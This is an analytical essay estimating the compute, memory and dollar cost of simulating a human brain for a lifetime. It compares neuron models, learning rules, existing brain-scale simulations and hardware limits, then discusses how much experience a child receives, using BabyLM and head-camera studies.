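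Simulating a brain with leaky integrate-and-fire neurons takes between 2e15 and 5e15 FLOP/s under event-driven counting, with ten operations for each spike that reaches a synapse. The standard rate of 1e15 FLOP/s is therefore slightly below the rate needed for about the least detailed spiking simulation that researchers use.

### Lifetime compute at each level

Multiplying each rate by 1e9 seconds gives the lifetime compute.

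| What the simulation represents | Rate (FLOP/s) | Lifetime compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard case, also the low end of Sandberg and Bostrom's range | 1e15 | 1e24 |
| Point neurons, synapses updated on spikes | 2e15 to 5e15 | 2e24 to 5e24 |
| Five-compartment neurons, synapses updated on spikes | 3e17 to 1e18 | 3e26 to 1e27 |
| Five-compartment neurons, everything updated every 0.1 ms | 1.4e19 | 1.4e28 |
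| Thousand-compartment neurons, synapses updated on spikes | 6e19 | 6e28 |
| Dettmers's estimate | 1e21 | 1e30 |
| High end of Sandberg and Bostrom's range | 1e30 | 1e39 |

Anyone who estimates that simulating a lifetime takes 1e24 FLOP is assuming that something close to point neurons would be enough. If each neuron needs five compartments, the upper bound rises by a factor of 300 to 1,000, even with an efficient event-driven program. A clock-driven program would need over ten times more compute than that, but the upper bound can be based on the most efficient program that does the job, so the event-driven figure applies wherever event-driven updating works.

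### A brain that can't form memories

Long-term plasticity is lasting change in synapses and wiring, and researchers think it underlies learning and memory. Zanichelli and colleagues leave it out of both their scenarios and point out that the resulting emulations couldn't form new memories. The Tsodyks-Markram model doesn't supply it, because the changes that model describes fade within seconds. If the moderately complex scenario started from a newborn's brain and ran for thirty simulated years, the brain would still have a newborn's synapses at the end. So 1.4e28 FLOP is an estimate of the compute needed to run a brain for a lifetime, and it leaves open how much compute training one would take.

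This matters less for the scenarios' intended purpose. An emulation of a particular adult would start with everything that person had already learned, and might behave plausibly for seconds or minutes with its synapses frozen. On their website, Zanichelli and colleagues define a minimal brain emulation by its neuron coverage, wiring, cell types, neuron models and timing, and don't mention learning. But Schons, one of the report's authors, argues in his essay *Building Brains on a Computer* that any viable emulation must include the changes in wiring that result from activity, along with several other components. He says no existing model has all of them.

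Adding a learning rule might not add much computation. The best-known candidate is spike-timing-dependent plasticity, which strengthens a synapse if the incoming spike arrives tens of milliseconds before the receiving neuron fires, and weakens it if the order is reversed. A program needs to apply the rule only when there are spikes. At 100 FLOP per spike and one spike a second, this adds 1.7e16 FLOP/s for the whole brain, about a thousandth of the clock-driven total.

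Some other models calculate how much calcium flows into the synapse and use the calcium level to determine how the synapse changes. Suppose tracking calcium takes eight operations per update, as the Tsodyks-Markram model does. Updating it every 0.1 milliseconds would add 1.4e19 FLOP/s. This would double the compute needed for a clock-driven simulation, and an event-driven one would lose its compute advantage unless a formula could also give the calcium level between spikes. If 100 updates a second were enough, tracking calcium would add only 1.4e17 FLOP/s, raising the event-driven total by less than half.

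Slower processes need even less computation. New synapses grow over days or weeks, so a simulation could update their growth once a second or less often. Spending a thousand operations on every synapse once a second would add just 1.7e17 FLOP/s. Overall, the 2026 analysis estimates that plasticity multiplies the computation by 1.5 to 3, with a central value of 2.

All these estimates are for existing learning rules, and nobody knows whether any of them would turn a simulated infant brain into an adult one. Zanichelli and colleagues note that simple spike-timing rules fail to capture how learning depends on the frequency of spikes or on bursts. More elaborate rules do better, but modellers fit them to neurons stimulated in the laboratory, and it is unclear whether they hold for natural activity. Long-term changes to synapses unfold over hours or days and involve chains of molecular reactions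 that are hard to follow in living tissue. Electron microscopy can show individual synapses, but it destroys the tissue, so researchers can't use it to look at the same synapse twice. According to the 2026 analysis, nobody has tried to work out the full set of rules for a single type of neuron.

According to the same analysis, learning depends on molecular detail more than moment-to-moment activity does. Benzodiazepines, a class of sedatives, impair memory formation, and lack of sleep disrupts the protein synthesis that helps stabilise memories. By contrast, some people who lose a large amount of brain tissue can still think and speak. This suggests that a good learning rule will have to reflect some biochemistry, but the simulation may not have to track individual molecules. For example, if a drug halves how much synapses strengthen, a modeller can represent that effect by halving one number.

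The learning rule needn't be exact, since people with quite different brain chemistry grow up to be competent. But it has to work for a billion simulated seconds, and the basic rule fails quickly. If synapses strengthen whenever the neurons on both sides are active together, the stronger synapses cause more joint activity, which strengthens them further. Modellers have to add stabilising terms to stop this runaway growth. A simulation could match recordings closely for a few minutes and still have a learning rule that would ruin it within a simulated month.

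The computation needed to simulate a brain that learns depends on how learning works. If the right learning rule resembles those that modellers already use, adding long-term plasticity changes the estimates in the table by a small factor. If learning depends on the detailed movements of molecules inside each synapse, the requirement could be much higher in Sandberg and Bostrom's range. Nobody has measured which is right, but slow chemical processes can usually be simulated with coarse updates, which is a reason to favour the lower estimate.

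### Whether dendrites do most of the work

Dettmers's case for a much higher rate begins with dendritic spikes, local electrical discharges that can start in one branch of a neuron and amplify signals in nearby branches. He says that researchers had known about these spikes for years, but didn't have techniques good enough to show that they matter for processing information until 2013. Measuring one requires attaching a tiny clamp to a dendrite, which few teams can do. In the visual system, dendritic spikes respond to the orientation of an object. Dettmers concluded that a single neuron does about as much as a small convolutional network, a type of AI program for recognising images.

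Dettmers's estimate of 1.075e21 FLOP/s, about 77 times the clock-driven figure for five-compartment neurons, comes from taking that comparison literally. A convolutional network slides a small grid of weights, or filter, over its input. For the granule cells of the cerebellum, which make up over half the neurons in the brain, Dettmers multiplied four dendrites by three branches and five time steps to get a filter of 60 weights. For the much larger Purkinje cells, also in the cerebellum, he used a filter of 10 × 1,000 × 5, or 50,000 weights, and about 100,000 input synapses. There are only about 100 million Purkinje cells, but he attributes by far the largest share of the cerebellum's computation to them.

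Several of these inputs are hard to justify. Dettmers chose five time steps because people need roughly 80 to 200 milliseconds to recognise an object, which is 2.4 to 6 frames of ordinary video. But the speed of a whole person's perception is weak evidence for how finely a simulation must divide time inside one cell. A convolution also does the same arithmetic whether or not an input is active, so it is inefficient in the same way as a clock-driven simulation.

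Dettmers knew that simulators solved the equations for a neuron with methods that needed less computation. He rejected these methods because, he said, one generally can't learn parameters with them, whereas developers routinely train the weights of a convolution. This objection was serious in 2015 but is much weaker now. Zanichelli and colleagues describe newer simulators that use Hodgkin-Huxley equations and work backwards from the error in a neuron's simulated voltage to find how to adjust its parameters, much as developers train AI systems. Fitting a model to recordings is different from a brain learning from experience, but these tools remove his main reason for replacing the equations with something that needs more computation. Dettmers acknowledged that his total also leaves out the computation needed to form memories, so it isn't an estimate for a brain that learns.

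Better evidence for complicated neurons comes from attempts to imitate them. David Beniaguev and colleagues at the Hebrew University were the group whose artificial network needed five to eight layers to copy one simulated cortical neuron. Aizenbud, Yoeli, Beniaguev and colleagues (2026), in *FCI neuron TCNs*, released the networks from a later study, which compared 24 neuron models. They trained a network of fixed size, with three layers of 128 units, to predict each neuron's spikes and voltage from its synaptic input. They then turned its prediction score, the AUC, into an index of complexity:

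FCI = log₁₀(1000(1 − AUC)) / log₁₀(1000(1 − 0.9))

An AUC of 1 means perfect prediction and 0.5 means guessing. The index is higher for neurons that are harder for the network to imitate. It is 0 when the network's AUC is 0.999, 0.5 when the AUC is 0.99, and 1 when the AUC is 0.9. The study concludes that the shape of the dendrites and the nonlinear response of synapses make human cortical neurons more complex by this measure.

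Simulating a brain with networks like these would take a lot of computation. Passing signals between a network's three layers takes at least 2 × 128 × 128 multiplications and about as many additions. If each network ran once per simulated millisecond, 86 billion of them would need at least 5.6e18 FLOP/s, almost twenty times as much as five-compartment neurons would need. This is closer to Dettmers's estimate than to the standard rate.

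But the index measures how hard it is for one kind of program to copy another. The neurons in the study were themselves computer models, so the compute needed to imitate them can't be the minimum needed to simulate them. The results also can't show how much any biology left out of the models matters. Dettmers needs evidence that learning gets worse when a simulation simplifies the dendrites.

### What fly and worm models have shown

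Small animals offer a more direct test, because researchers have complete wiring diagrams for some of them. Schons describes a 2024 model from the University of California, Berkeley that used the complete wiring of a fruit fly's brain, which has roughly 140,000 neurons. The model calculated each neuron's firing rate from its inputs, the strength of its connections and whether each connection was excitatory or inhibitory. The researchers sent simulated sugar signals into the taste neurons and let the activity spread. The firing rates and rhythms matched recordings from real flies reasonably well, and the model reproduced the brain activity behind feeding and grooming.

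This result gives some support to the view that simple neurons are enough. The model had no elaborate dendrites or molecular machinery, and much of its success seems to come from the wiring diagram. However, the researchers silenced most of the simulated brain so that it wouldn't interfere with the feeding response, and the model didn't learn. The result shows that wiring and simple neurons can explain some short, largely built-in responses, but most behaviour in a human lifetime is neither short nor built in.

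The roundworm *C. elegans* has only about 300 neurons, and researchers have had its wiring diagram for decades. Zanichelli and colleagues (2026) report that simulations now reproduce some of its basic behaviours by linking the nervous system to a simulated body and surroundings. BAAIWorm, which they consider the most advanced of these simulations, can move like a worm, but its synapses have fixed strengths and it can't learn.

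Nobody can fully simulate the 300 neurons of the worm C. elegans, but this is weak evidence that simple neuron models are inadequate, because a detailed model with the wrong parameters would also fail. Critics of brain emulation often cite the worm, and Schons replies that the main shortage is data. A wiring diagram doesn't show how strongly each neuron responds or how fast it recovers. The best recordings cover only about half of the worm's neurons, for a few minutes, while it is held still, because a crawling worm twists too much for current software to follow. Zanichelli and colleagues cite an analysis suggesting that models trained purely on recordings would need almost ten times the existing data to predict the worm's neural activity well.

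For the same reason, Zanichelli and colleagues recommend collecting wiring, activity and molecular data from the same individual worms, fish larvae and flies, then finding out which details a model can leave out. Fruit flies learn and remember, so researchers could add a plasticity rule to a fly model and check whether it learns what a real fly learns from the same experience. Using the compute estimates above, simulating a fly brain with five-compartment neurons and 50 million synapses takes about 4.5e12 FLOP/s even when clock-driven, less than a twentieth of the peak speed of one V100 chip.

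## What brain-scale simulations cost on real machines

A single graphics chip (GPU) could in theory simulate a fly's brain, but a network with as many neurons as a human brain takes thousands of them and still runs slowly. *Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain* (Lu, Du and colleagues, 2022) describes a simulation of 86 billion neurons on 14,012 GPUs, which developers also use to train AI. The model used leaky integrate-and-fire point neurons connected by 47.8 trillion synapses. Its wiring was based on brain scans of one of the researchers. Scans show roughly how strongly one small cube of tissue connects to another, but not the individual synapses, so the program drew those at random to match the scanned connection strengths.

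The simulation ran more slowly when its neurons fired more often. One second of brain activity took 65 seconds of machine time at an average of 7 spikes per second, 79 seconds at 15 and 119 seconds at 30. The speed people sometimes quote for this simulation, 1/120 of real time, therefore applies only at 30 spikes per second, far above the 0.1 to 1 that Carlsmith considers most plausible for a real brain. Extending the trend down to one spike per second suggests about 50 seconds, so a quieter network would be only a little faster. Thirty years of simulated life would take 3,600 years at 1/120 of real time and nearly 2,000 years at 1/65.

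The network also had fewer connections per neuron than a brain. Each cortical neuron had about 1,000 inputs, compared with the usual estimate of 7,000. Lu and colleagues say they couldn't match the real density because of memory access and communication between chips. The count of 47.8 trillion connections may also be too high. Multiplying the neurons in each region by their average number of inputs gives 23.9 trillion, or half as many. The model has two types of excitatory receptor and two types of inhibitory receptor, so the researchers probably counted each connection twice, once for each type.

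Lu and colleagues say they left out changing synaptic weights, so the network did not learn. Instead, they adjusted the strength of the synapses until the simulated blood-oxygen signal resembled the fMRI recordings of the person they had scanned. With the person at rest, the two signals had an average correlation of 0.93. In a task where the person rated pictures, the average correlation was 0.53, and ratings predicted from the simulated activity had a correlation of 0.575 with the real ones. But the researchers had fed recorded activity from the person's visual cortex into the simulation, and a separate statistical model turned the output into ratings. The result is evidence that a large network can fit a coarse recording of one brain, but it is little evidence about whether the same network could develop through learning.

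The runs were also short. *Digital Twin Brain* (Lu, Zeng and colleagues, 2023), a technical paper on the same simulator, reports timings collected over four simulated seconds, with the speed calculated from the last 0.8. A lifetime is about 250 million times longer than four seconds. With a time step of 1 millisecond, the voltages after one second already differed by about 5% from those computed with a much finer step, and the error grew in longer runs. That may not matter to the argument from lifetime compute, which doesn't depend on a simulated brain following any particular real one, but nobody has checked whether such a network stays stable for even a simulated day.

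Earlier simulations were mostly slower, as a survey in the technical paper shows.

| Simulation | Neurons | Synapses | Time step | Seconds per simulated second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spiking network, K computer | 1.86 billion | 11.1 trillion | 0.1 ms | 2,481 |
| Cortical network, K computer | 6.04 billion | 24.5 trillion | 0.1 ms | 322 |
| Human-scale cerebellum, K computer | 68 billion | not given | 0.1 ms | 416 |
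| Compass, Blue Gene/Q | 65 billion | 16 trillion | 1 ms | 388 |
| Cat-scale cerebellum, Shoubu | 1 billion | not given | 1 ms | 0.78 |
| Lu and colleagues | 86 billion | 47.8 trillion | 1 ms | 65 to 119 |

The time step strongly affects these comparisons. The cortical network on the K computer, a Japanese supercomputer, took about 32 milliseconds of machine time per step, and the network of 86 billion neurons took 65. Much of the improvement in the last column comes from taking a tenth as many steps. The only simulation in the table that ran faster than real time was of a cerebellum the size of a cat's, and most neurons in the cerebellum have few synapses.

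More recent work has increased the number of synapses. Tangermann's *Scientists Preparing to Simulate Human Brain on Supercomputer* reports that a team at the Jülich Research Centre in Germany showed that the supercomputer JUPITER could run a spiking network with 20 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses, about as many as in the human cortex. *CerebroSim* (2026) presents a simulator for the same number of synapses on another supercomputer, LineShine. Tangermann also quotes Thomas Nowotny of the University of Sussex, who cautions that researchers can make simulations the size of a brain but can't yet simulate the brain itself.

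### More detail in a smaller brain

A 2025 simulation of the mouse cortex had about a ten-thousandth as many neurons but modelled each one in far more detail. It covered 26 billion synapses and 86 connected brain regions, according to the University of Electro-Communications (2025) in Tokyo, which built it with the Allen Institute in Seattle. The model divided each neuron's branching tree into many compartments and tracked the ions and voltage in each, according to the Allen Institute's *One of world's most detailed virtual brain simulations is changing how we study the brain*. The simulated cortex was at rest, so this run didn't test learning either.

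*CerebroSim* reports that the simulation used 145,728 nodes of Fugaku and reached an estimated 7.31e15 FLOP/s. That is less than 2% of Fugaku's peak speed. The real-time factor is less well documented. An unsigned web article, *Fugaku supercomputer powers detailed mouse brain simulation*, says that simulating one second of brain activity took no more than 32 seconds.

If both figures describe the same run, each simulated second took up to 2.3e17 FLOP, or about 2.6e10 per neuron. That is about 7,500 times the figure for a five-compartment neuron in the estimates above, presumably because of extra compartments, more types of ion channel and the way the program solves the equations. If all 86 billion neurons in a human brain needed this much computation, the brain would need about 2e21 FLOP/s, twice Dettmers's estimate, and a lifetime would take 2e30 FLOP. Most human neurons are small cells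 in the cerebellum that would need less detail, and counting only the 16 billion in the cortex reduces the rate to 4e20 FLOP/s. Computation on either scale is necessary only if learning depends on the extra detail.

Anton Arkhipov worked on this simulation and co-wrote the report by Zanichelli and colleagues. He told GeekWire that simulations on the scale of a monkey's brain are now technically feasible, but that making them biologically realistic would take much more experimental data and model building.

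### Why the arithmetic units wait

Each GPU in the simulation of 86 billion neurons had a peak speed of about 9e12 FLOP/s. It reached 1.5e11 FLOP/s in the fastest part of the calculation, but only 2e9 to 5e9 when adding up the spikes that had arrived at each neuron, which is about one two-thousandth of its peak at best. Lu and colleagues put this down to the scattered memory access that sparse spikes require.

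A FLOP count leaves out the work of holding every synapse's state in memory, moving it to the arithmetic units and passing spikes between chips.

The 2026 analysis that estimated 3e17 to 1e18 FLOP/s for an event-driven simulation also estimated how many H100s the simulation would need. The H100 is an Nvidia GPU for AI with 80 gigabytes of fast memory, which can supply about 3 terabytes of data per second. An AI model helped produce these estimates, which are rough. They also start from the per-neuron and per-synapse figures that Zanichelli and colleagues published, so the two sources aren't independent.

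Suppose each of 170 trillion synapses takes 16 bytes. Together they fill 2.7 petabytes (2.7e15 bytes), which is the memory of 34,000 H100s. A clock-driven simulation has to read all of this 10,000 times per simulated second:

1.7e14 synapses × 16 bytes × 10,000 per second ≈ 2.7e19 bytes per second.

Moving that much data would take 9 million H100s at 3e12 bytes per second each, while the arithmetic alone would take only 209,000. Clever use of the small, fast memory inside each chip might reduce the 9 million to about 900,000, but moving data would still be the bottleneck.

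Event-driven updating removes most of this traffic. At one spike per second and 64 bytes for each reading and rewriting, the traffic falls to 1.1e16 bytes per second. Every synapse still has to be stored in memory between spikes. Long-term plasticity increases the memory needed, because the simulation has to store a record of each learning synapse's recent activity as well as its strength.

| What the chips have to do | H100s if every synapse updates every 0.1 ms | H100s if synapses update on spikes, with long-term plasticity |
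|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 209,000 | 2,500 to 8,000 |
| Move data from memory | 9 million | 12,000 to 36,000 |
| Hold the data | 34,000 | about 40,000 |

The largest number in each column determines how many chips the simulation needs. With event-driven updating, that is the number needed to hold the data, though moving the data takes nearly as many. The estimate for moving data assumes that scattered reads reach 10 to 30% of a chip's advertised memory speed. If neurons fired three times per second on average, moving data could easily become the main limit again.

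In the analysis, deleting the weakest synapses reduces the 40,000 chips to a central estimate of 20,000, with a range of 10,000 to 40,000 depending on how many synapses the simulation can do without. No one has tested such deletions in a detailed brain simulation, and in a brain that is still learning, a deleted synapse might otherwise have grown stronger.

### Keeping thousands of chips in step

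A neuron on one chip may receive a spike from a neuron on any other, so every chip has to wait for the slowest one to finish each round of work before starting the next. In Lu and colleagues' simulation, some chips had far more to send because some regions had many more connections than others. The researchers put strongly connected neurons on the same GPU and passed messages between groups of GPUs through relays. Placing the neurons this way cut the heaviest traffic between chips by up to about half.

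They also tested how much of the difficulty came from the brain's wiring by simulating an artificial network with the same number of neurons and inputs, but with each region connected to just two neighbours. This simulation ran much faster, so a benchmark on a simple network can make a machine look better suited to simulating a brain than it is.

To run in real time with a step of 0.1 milliseconds, a simulation must finish all the computation and communication for each step in 100 microseconds. With 20,000 H100s, each chip holds about 4.3 million neurons, and updating five compartments in each neuron takes about 11 microseconds. At five times real time, each step has to finish in 20 microseconds, which leaves 9 for the synapses and all communication. At ten times real time, updating the neurons alone takes longer than the 10 microseconds available. At a hundred times, the 1 microsecond available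 is about as long as a single message and reply between chips takes, so adding more chips would not help.

Existing simulations run far below these speeds. The simulation of 86 billion neurons takes 65 milliseconds per step, which is 650 times too slow for real time if each step covers 0.1 milliseconds. A program can relax the deadline somewhat by exchanging spikes less often than it updates neurons. Lu and colleagues always exchange spikes once per simulated millisecond, even when they update neurons more often.

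Faster chips will help less than their FLOP/s figures suggest. Zanichelli and colleagues report that peak arithmetic speed has grown about threefold every two years, while memory bandwidth has grown 1.6-fold and bandwidth between chips 1.4-fold. At those rates, arithmetic would become about 240 times faster over ten years, but memory transfer would become only about 10 times faster and transfer between chips about 5 times faster. Memory capacity has lagged too. El Capitan, a recent American supercomputer, has about 42,000 times the processing power of Japan's Earth Simulator of 2004, but only 540 times the memory.

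### Chips built for spikes

Neuromorphic computers are designed to run spiking networks. They place small amounts of memory close to the circuits that use it and do most of their work only when a spike arrives, which avoids much of the waste described above. IBM's TrueNorth chip, from 2014, has a million neurons and 256 million synapses. Hala Point, an Intel system at Sandia National Laboratories, has 1.15 billion neurons and 128 billion synapses, according to Zanichelli and colleagues.

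Seventy-five Hala Point systems would have enough neurons for a human brain, but holding 170 trillion synapses would take about 1,300. Although the design reduces data traffic and energy use, it still has to store every connection. The chip also needs simple neuron models, and Hodgkin-Huxley neurons are hard to adapt to it.

SpiNNaker2, a chip design from Dresden, is more flexible because it uses many small programmable processors. Peddie (2026) reports in *Sparxity brings sparse computing to Jülich* that Sparxity, the company that sells it, has installed JUBIS, a system with 656,640 processor cores, at the Jülich Supercomputing Centre. Sparxity is expanding into running AI models. It claims large savings in machine learning, optimisation and certain scientific calculations, but none of these claims is a measurement of a brain-scale simulation. Such machines might eventually make a simulated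 lifetime much cheaper, but for now GPUs give a firmer basis for estimating the price.

### The price of thirty years

Renting an H100 costs about $2 an hour. For 20,000 of them running in real time, thirty years comes to

20,000 × $2 × 263,000 hours ≈ $10.5 billion.

Using 10,000 to 40,000 chips would cost between $5 billion and $21 billion. If the same 20,000 chips could run the simulation at five times real time, they would finish in six years for $2.1 billion. The total FLOP would be the same, but the price would fall because the simulation would occupy the memory for a fifth as long.

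The lower price is hard to reconcile with the estimated data traffic. Running at five times real-time speed would need 5.5e16 bytes per second. The chips could supply 6e16 only if they read everything at full speed, and scattered reads are much slower. The faster run becomes plausible if neurons fire about 0.1 times per second instead of once, which would cut the traffic by a factor of ten.

Ordinary AI training costs far less per operation. An H100 can do about 1e15 FLOP/s on the dense multiplication that makes up most of training. If a developer sustains 40% of that speed, 1e24 FLOP takes about 700,000 GPU-hours, or $1.4 million. The simulated lifetime costs $10.5 billion, which is 7,500 times as much.

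The simulation costs more partly because, with five-compartment neurons, a lifetime takes 300 to 1,000 times as many FLOP as the standard estimate of 1e24. Each FLOP also costs roughly 8 to 25 times as much. Most of an H100's advertised speed comes from its circuits for dense matrix multiplication, which are little use for a brain's sparse connections, as Cannell argued about the RTX 4090. The chip's other circuits do about 1.3e14 FLOP/s at the same precision. Since the simulation needs all 20,000 chips for their memory, even those circuits would be idle more than half the time.

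Training and brain simulation also use memory differently. In training, a chip can fetch a connection weight once and apply it to many examples before fetching the next. In a single simulated brain, a spike uses each synapse once, for about 100 operations on 64 bytes of data. An H100 could do more than 2,000 operations on its ordinary circuits in the time it takes to move those 64 bytes. Simulating several lives at once wouldn't let the chip reuse the data it fetched, because each brain would soon have different synapses, unless the copies could somehow pool what they learned.

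Simplifying the neurons would save a lot of arithmetic but hardly any money, because the connections would still have to fit in memory. The simulation of 86 billion point neurons filled about 224 terabytes of GPU memory, or 9.4 bytes for each of its 23.9 trillion connections. At that rate, 170 trillion connections would take 1.6 petabytes, almost exactly the memory of 20,000 H100s. So simulating a lifetime in real time with point neurons would also cost around $10 billion, even though it would take only 2e24 to 5e24 FLOP. The same number of FLOP would cost $3 million to $7 million if used for AI training.

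This calculation is also a check on the estimate of 20,000 chips, since it starts from a simulation that people have run. The two agree partly by luck, because the point neurons stored nothing for long-term plasticity and the other estimate assumes that many synapses can be deleted. Still, both come to one or two petabytes of memory. As another rough check, El Capitan has 5.4 petabytes of fast memory, enough for the whole simulation with plasticity and no deleted synapses. Zanichelli and colleagues put the typical price of a supercomputer in its class at $600 million. If such a machine lasts five years, simulating thirty years in real time would wear out six, costing $3.6 billion before electricity and staff.

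The assumption that the simulation runs in real time has no similar support. At 7 spikes per second, the 23.9 trillion connections in Lu and colleagues' network received about 1.7e14 spikes per simulated second, the same number as 170 trillion synapses at one spike per second. Their GPUs took 65 seconds to process them. 20,000 H100s have a little over four times the memory bandwidth of that cluster, so if speed rose in proportion, they would take about 15 seconds, and simulating a lifetime would cost around $160 billion and take 450 years. This ignores the extra work of simulating more detailed neurons and using shorter time steps. Better software could recover much of the lost speed, since at the analysis's figure of 64 bytes per spike, the original cluster's memory could have delivered all the data in under a second. But no one has yet run a brain-scale network in real time, so the $10.5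 billion estimate assumes a much more efficient simulation than any so far.

At $40,000 an hour, a single attempt at training a simulated brain costs just under $1 million per simulated day and about $29 million per simulated month. A well-funded group could therefore afford to find out whether a learning rule fails within the first few weeks. But if the flaw appeared only at a simulated age of ten, the group would already have spent $3.5 billion.

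## The length and content of a lifetime's experience

The $10.5 billion estimate covers thirty years of simulated life. Many people are competent well before thirty, and the cost would fall in proportion if fewer years were enough.

### How many seconds

The table gives the alternatives at the standard rate of 1e15 FLOP/s. Where it counts only waking time, it assumes sixteen hours a day.

| Time counted | Seconds | Lifetime compute (FLOP) |
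|---|---|---|
| 30 years | 9.5e8 | 9.5e23 |
| 30 years, awake | 6.3e8 | 6.3e23 |
| 18 years | 5.7e8 | 5.7e23 |
| 15 years | 4.7e8 | 4.7e23 |
| 18 years, awake | 3.8e8 | 3.8e23 |
| 15 years, awake | 3.2e8 | 3.2e23 |

The smallest total is a third of the largest, and extending the training to age 35, when some surgeons finish theirs, would add only a sixth. By comparison, giving each neuron five compartments raises the standard total at least 300-fold.

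Byrnes argues for the short end of the range in *Brain-inspired AGI and the “lifetime anchor”*. The smartest 15-year-olds program better than most adults, he says, and they didn't spend every minute learning as efficiently as possible. An upper bound can be based on one exceptional child, because that child shows that fifteen years of experience can be enough. But the simulation would then need to start from a brain as good as that child's was at birth, and a developer who started with a typical newborn's brain might get a typical 15-year-old.

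Leaving out sleep is riskier, because the sleeping brain is still active and helps stabilise memories. A developer who left it out would have to show that the simulated brain still learned, so the safer upper bound includes sleep.

### What a child takes in

*Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025) says that children can acquire language from less than 100 million words. Recordings from head-mounted cameras allow a rough check. One collection, SAYCam, follows three children between the ages of 6 and 32 months. In *On the robustness of modeling grounded word learning through a child's egocentric input*, Vong and Lake (2025) ran about 500 hours of it through speech-recognition software and got 266,000 utterances, or about 530 an hour. If each utterance has five words and a small child is awake for ten hours a day, that comes to about 10 million words a year, including the child's own. At that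 rate, 100 million words would take about ten years. Families may talk more than usual when the camera is on, which would make the true rate lower.

As plain text, 100 million words take up about 600 megabytes. A reader commenting on Byrnes's essay estimated, without giving a source, that the retina receives about 1e16 bits of input by the age of thirty. That is 1.25 petabytes, or about two million times as much as the text. Thirty years of life include about 175,000 waking hours.

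Cameras have captured very little of any one child's experience. The SAYCam families recorded for about two hours a week, according to *Do Blind Spots Matter for Word-Referent Mapping?* (2025). The 194 hours of video from one child, known as S, span the ages of 6 to 30 months. S was probably awake for over 7,000 hours in that time, so the video covers less than 3% of S's waking hours.

The raw quantity of data in a lifetime's experience greatly overstates how much there is to learn from it, because one moment looks much like the next. Aw, Kotar and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners*, trained a network to predict a video frame from one a fraction of a second earlier and a few small patches of the new frame. On 100 internet videos, supplying 10% of the patches removed 90% of the error in predicting the others. The network could therefore work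 out most of the new frame from the old one and a few hints about what had moved.

The speech a child hears also has little to do with what is in view. Lin, Rust and colleagues (2026) measured this in *EgoBabyVLM* using BabyView, a collection with 863 hours of video from children's head cameras. They used an existing AI model to score how well the speech fit the video, first for the real pairs and then after shuffling the pairs at random. Their measure is 0 if shuffling makes no difference and 1 if the two sets of scores don't overlap at all. It was 0.916 for captioned photographs, 0.193 for instructional videos and 0.012 for BabyView. With a second scoring model, the BabyView figure was 0.059. The measure only compares words with what the camera shows at that moment, so it misses a parent talking about a dog that has just left the room, even though a child who remembers the dog may still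 learn something.

Exploration and teaching are harder to quantify. A head camera doesn't show which sights a child brought about by crawling, grabbing or throwing things. Time in school is easier to estimate. Twelve years at 1,000 hours a year would be 12,000 hours, about 11% of waking life up to 18. People learn much of what employers pay for in those hours and by reading, so the words needed to learn to talk are only part of what an adult has taken in. Another of Byrnes's commenters guessed that the words a person hears, reads and thinks in a lifetime total about a billion or fewer.

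### Language models on a child's ration of words

Experiments with existing AI methods can show how much a machine far simpler than a brain learns from a child's experience, and what it fails to learn.

In BabyLM, a yearly competition that began in 2023, researchers train the best language model they can on at most 100 million words, or 10 million in a smaller division. Entrants may use their own text or the organisers' collection. For the 2025 round, *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) lists about 29 million words of speech to children, 26 million from children's stories, 20 million from film subtitles, 15 million from a simplified Wikipedia and 9 million from adult conversations. The main grammar test uses pairs of sentences that differ in one grammatical point. A model passes an item if it gives the correct sentence a higher probability.

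According to *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge*, the winners of the challenge's first round outperformed models trained on trillions of words. But *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax learning* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) compared leading entries and related studies and found that models trained on realistic amounts and kinds of text generally score below human level on grammar tests. Making the text more like what children hear had mixed effects.

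Bazin and colleagues also doubt that the training resembles a childhood. Only about 10% of the training text for the 2024 winner was speech to children, and the 2025 winner in the 10-million-word division used none. Models go through the same text repeatedly, whereas a child hears each sentence once. The organisers of the early rounds set no limit on repetition, reasoning that people can go back over their memories. Since 2025 they have allowed at most ten passes, or a billion words counting repeats.

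Some abilities didn't appear at all. Larger language models can learn a new task from a few examples in their instructions, but Charpentier and colleagues concluded that 100 million words are too few for this ability to develop reliably. They cite earlier work that found the necessary mechanism only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of training. Adding other kinds of experience to text hasn't helped much so far. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Gul, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) reports that no entry trained on both pictures and text beat the organisers' own baselines, and that no model trained with feedback from a teacher model beat those trained on text alone.

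These models use almost none of a lifetime's compute, so their results don't show that a lifetime's compute is too little. One of the 2025 baselines had about 120 million adjustable connections and trained on 1.6 billion tokens, counting repeats. By the usual rule of thumb of six FLOP per connection per token, its training took about 1.2e18 FLOP, which a brain running at 1e15 FLOP/s would perform in twenty minutes. Gul and colleagues chose not to limit compute, and note that by some estimates the entries are unlikely to exceed what is available to children. The models had a child's supply of words but roughly a millionth of the standard lifetime compute. It is an open question whether a machine could learn much more from the same words with a million times as much compute. Entries that used more compute tended to score better in the 2024 round, but the correlation was weaker in 2025.

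### Learning from a child's own view

Head-camera experiments come closer to what a child receives. In 2024 Vong and colleagues trained a network on 61 hours of video from S. As Vong and Lake describe it, one half of the network turned a video frame into a list of numbers, and the other half did the same for the words someone was saying at about that time. Training made the two lists more similar if they came from the same moment and less similar if they didn't. In the test, the network was given a word and four frames and had to pick the frame that showed the thing named. It was right 61.6% of the time across 22 common categories, where guessing would score 25%. CLIP, an AI model trained on captioned images from across the web, scored only 66.7%, partly because some of the categories, such as "floor" and "hand", are ambiguous.

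The 2025 follow-up trained a separate network on each of the three SAYCam children and used a new test of 41 categories. The best networks for the three children scored 51%, 49% and 43%. After watching some of the videos, the researchers suspected that the lowest score was low because the parents in that home often talked to each other about things that weren't in view. Training on about 3.5 times as much material from S as in 2024 helped only a little, bringing the network to 63.2% on the original test.

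Lin and colleagues got much worse results from BabyView. They trained two kinds of network, then tested them on nouns, adjectives and eight grammatical constructions, where guessing would score 50%. The networks averaged 53.6% and 50.5%, compared with 66.5% and 61.9% when trained on a similar amount of captioned photographs. The two studies conflict less than they appear to, because Vong and Lake tested a few dozen common nouns, using pictures from the child's own surroundings, while Lin and colleagues drew words from the whole training vocabulary, including rare ones.

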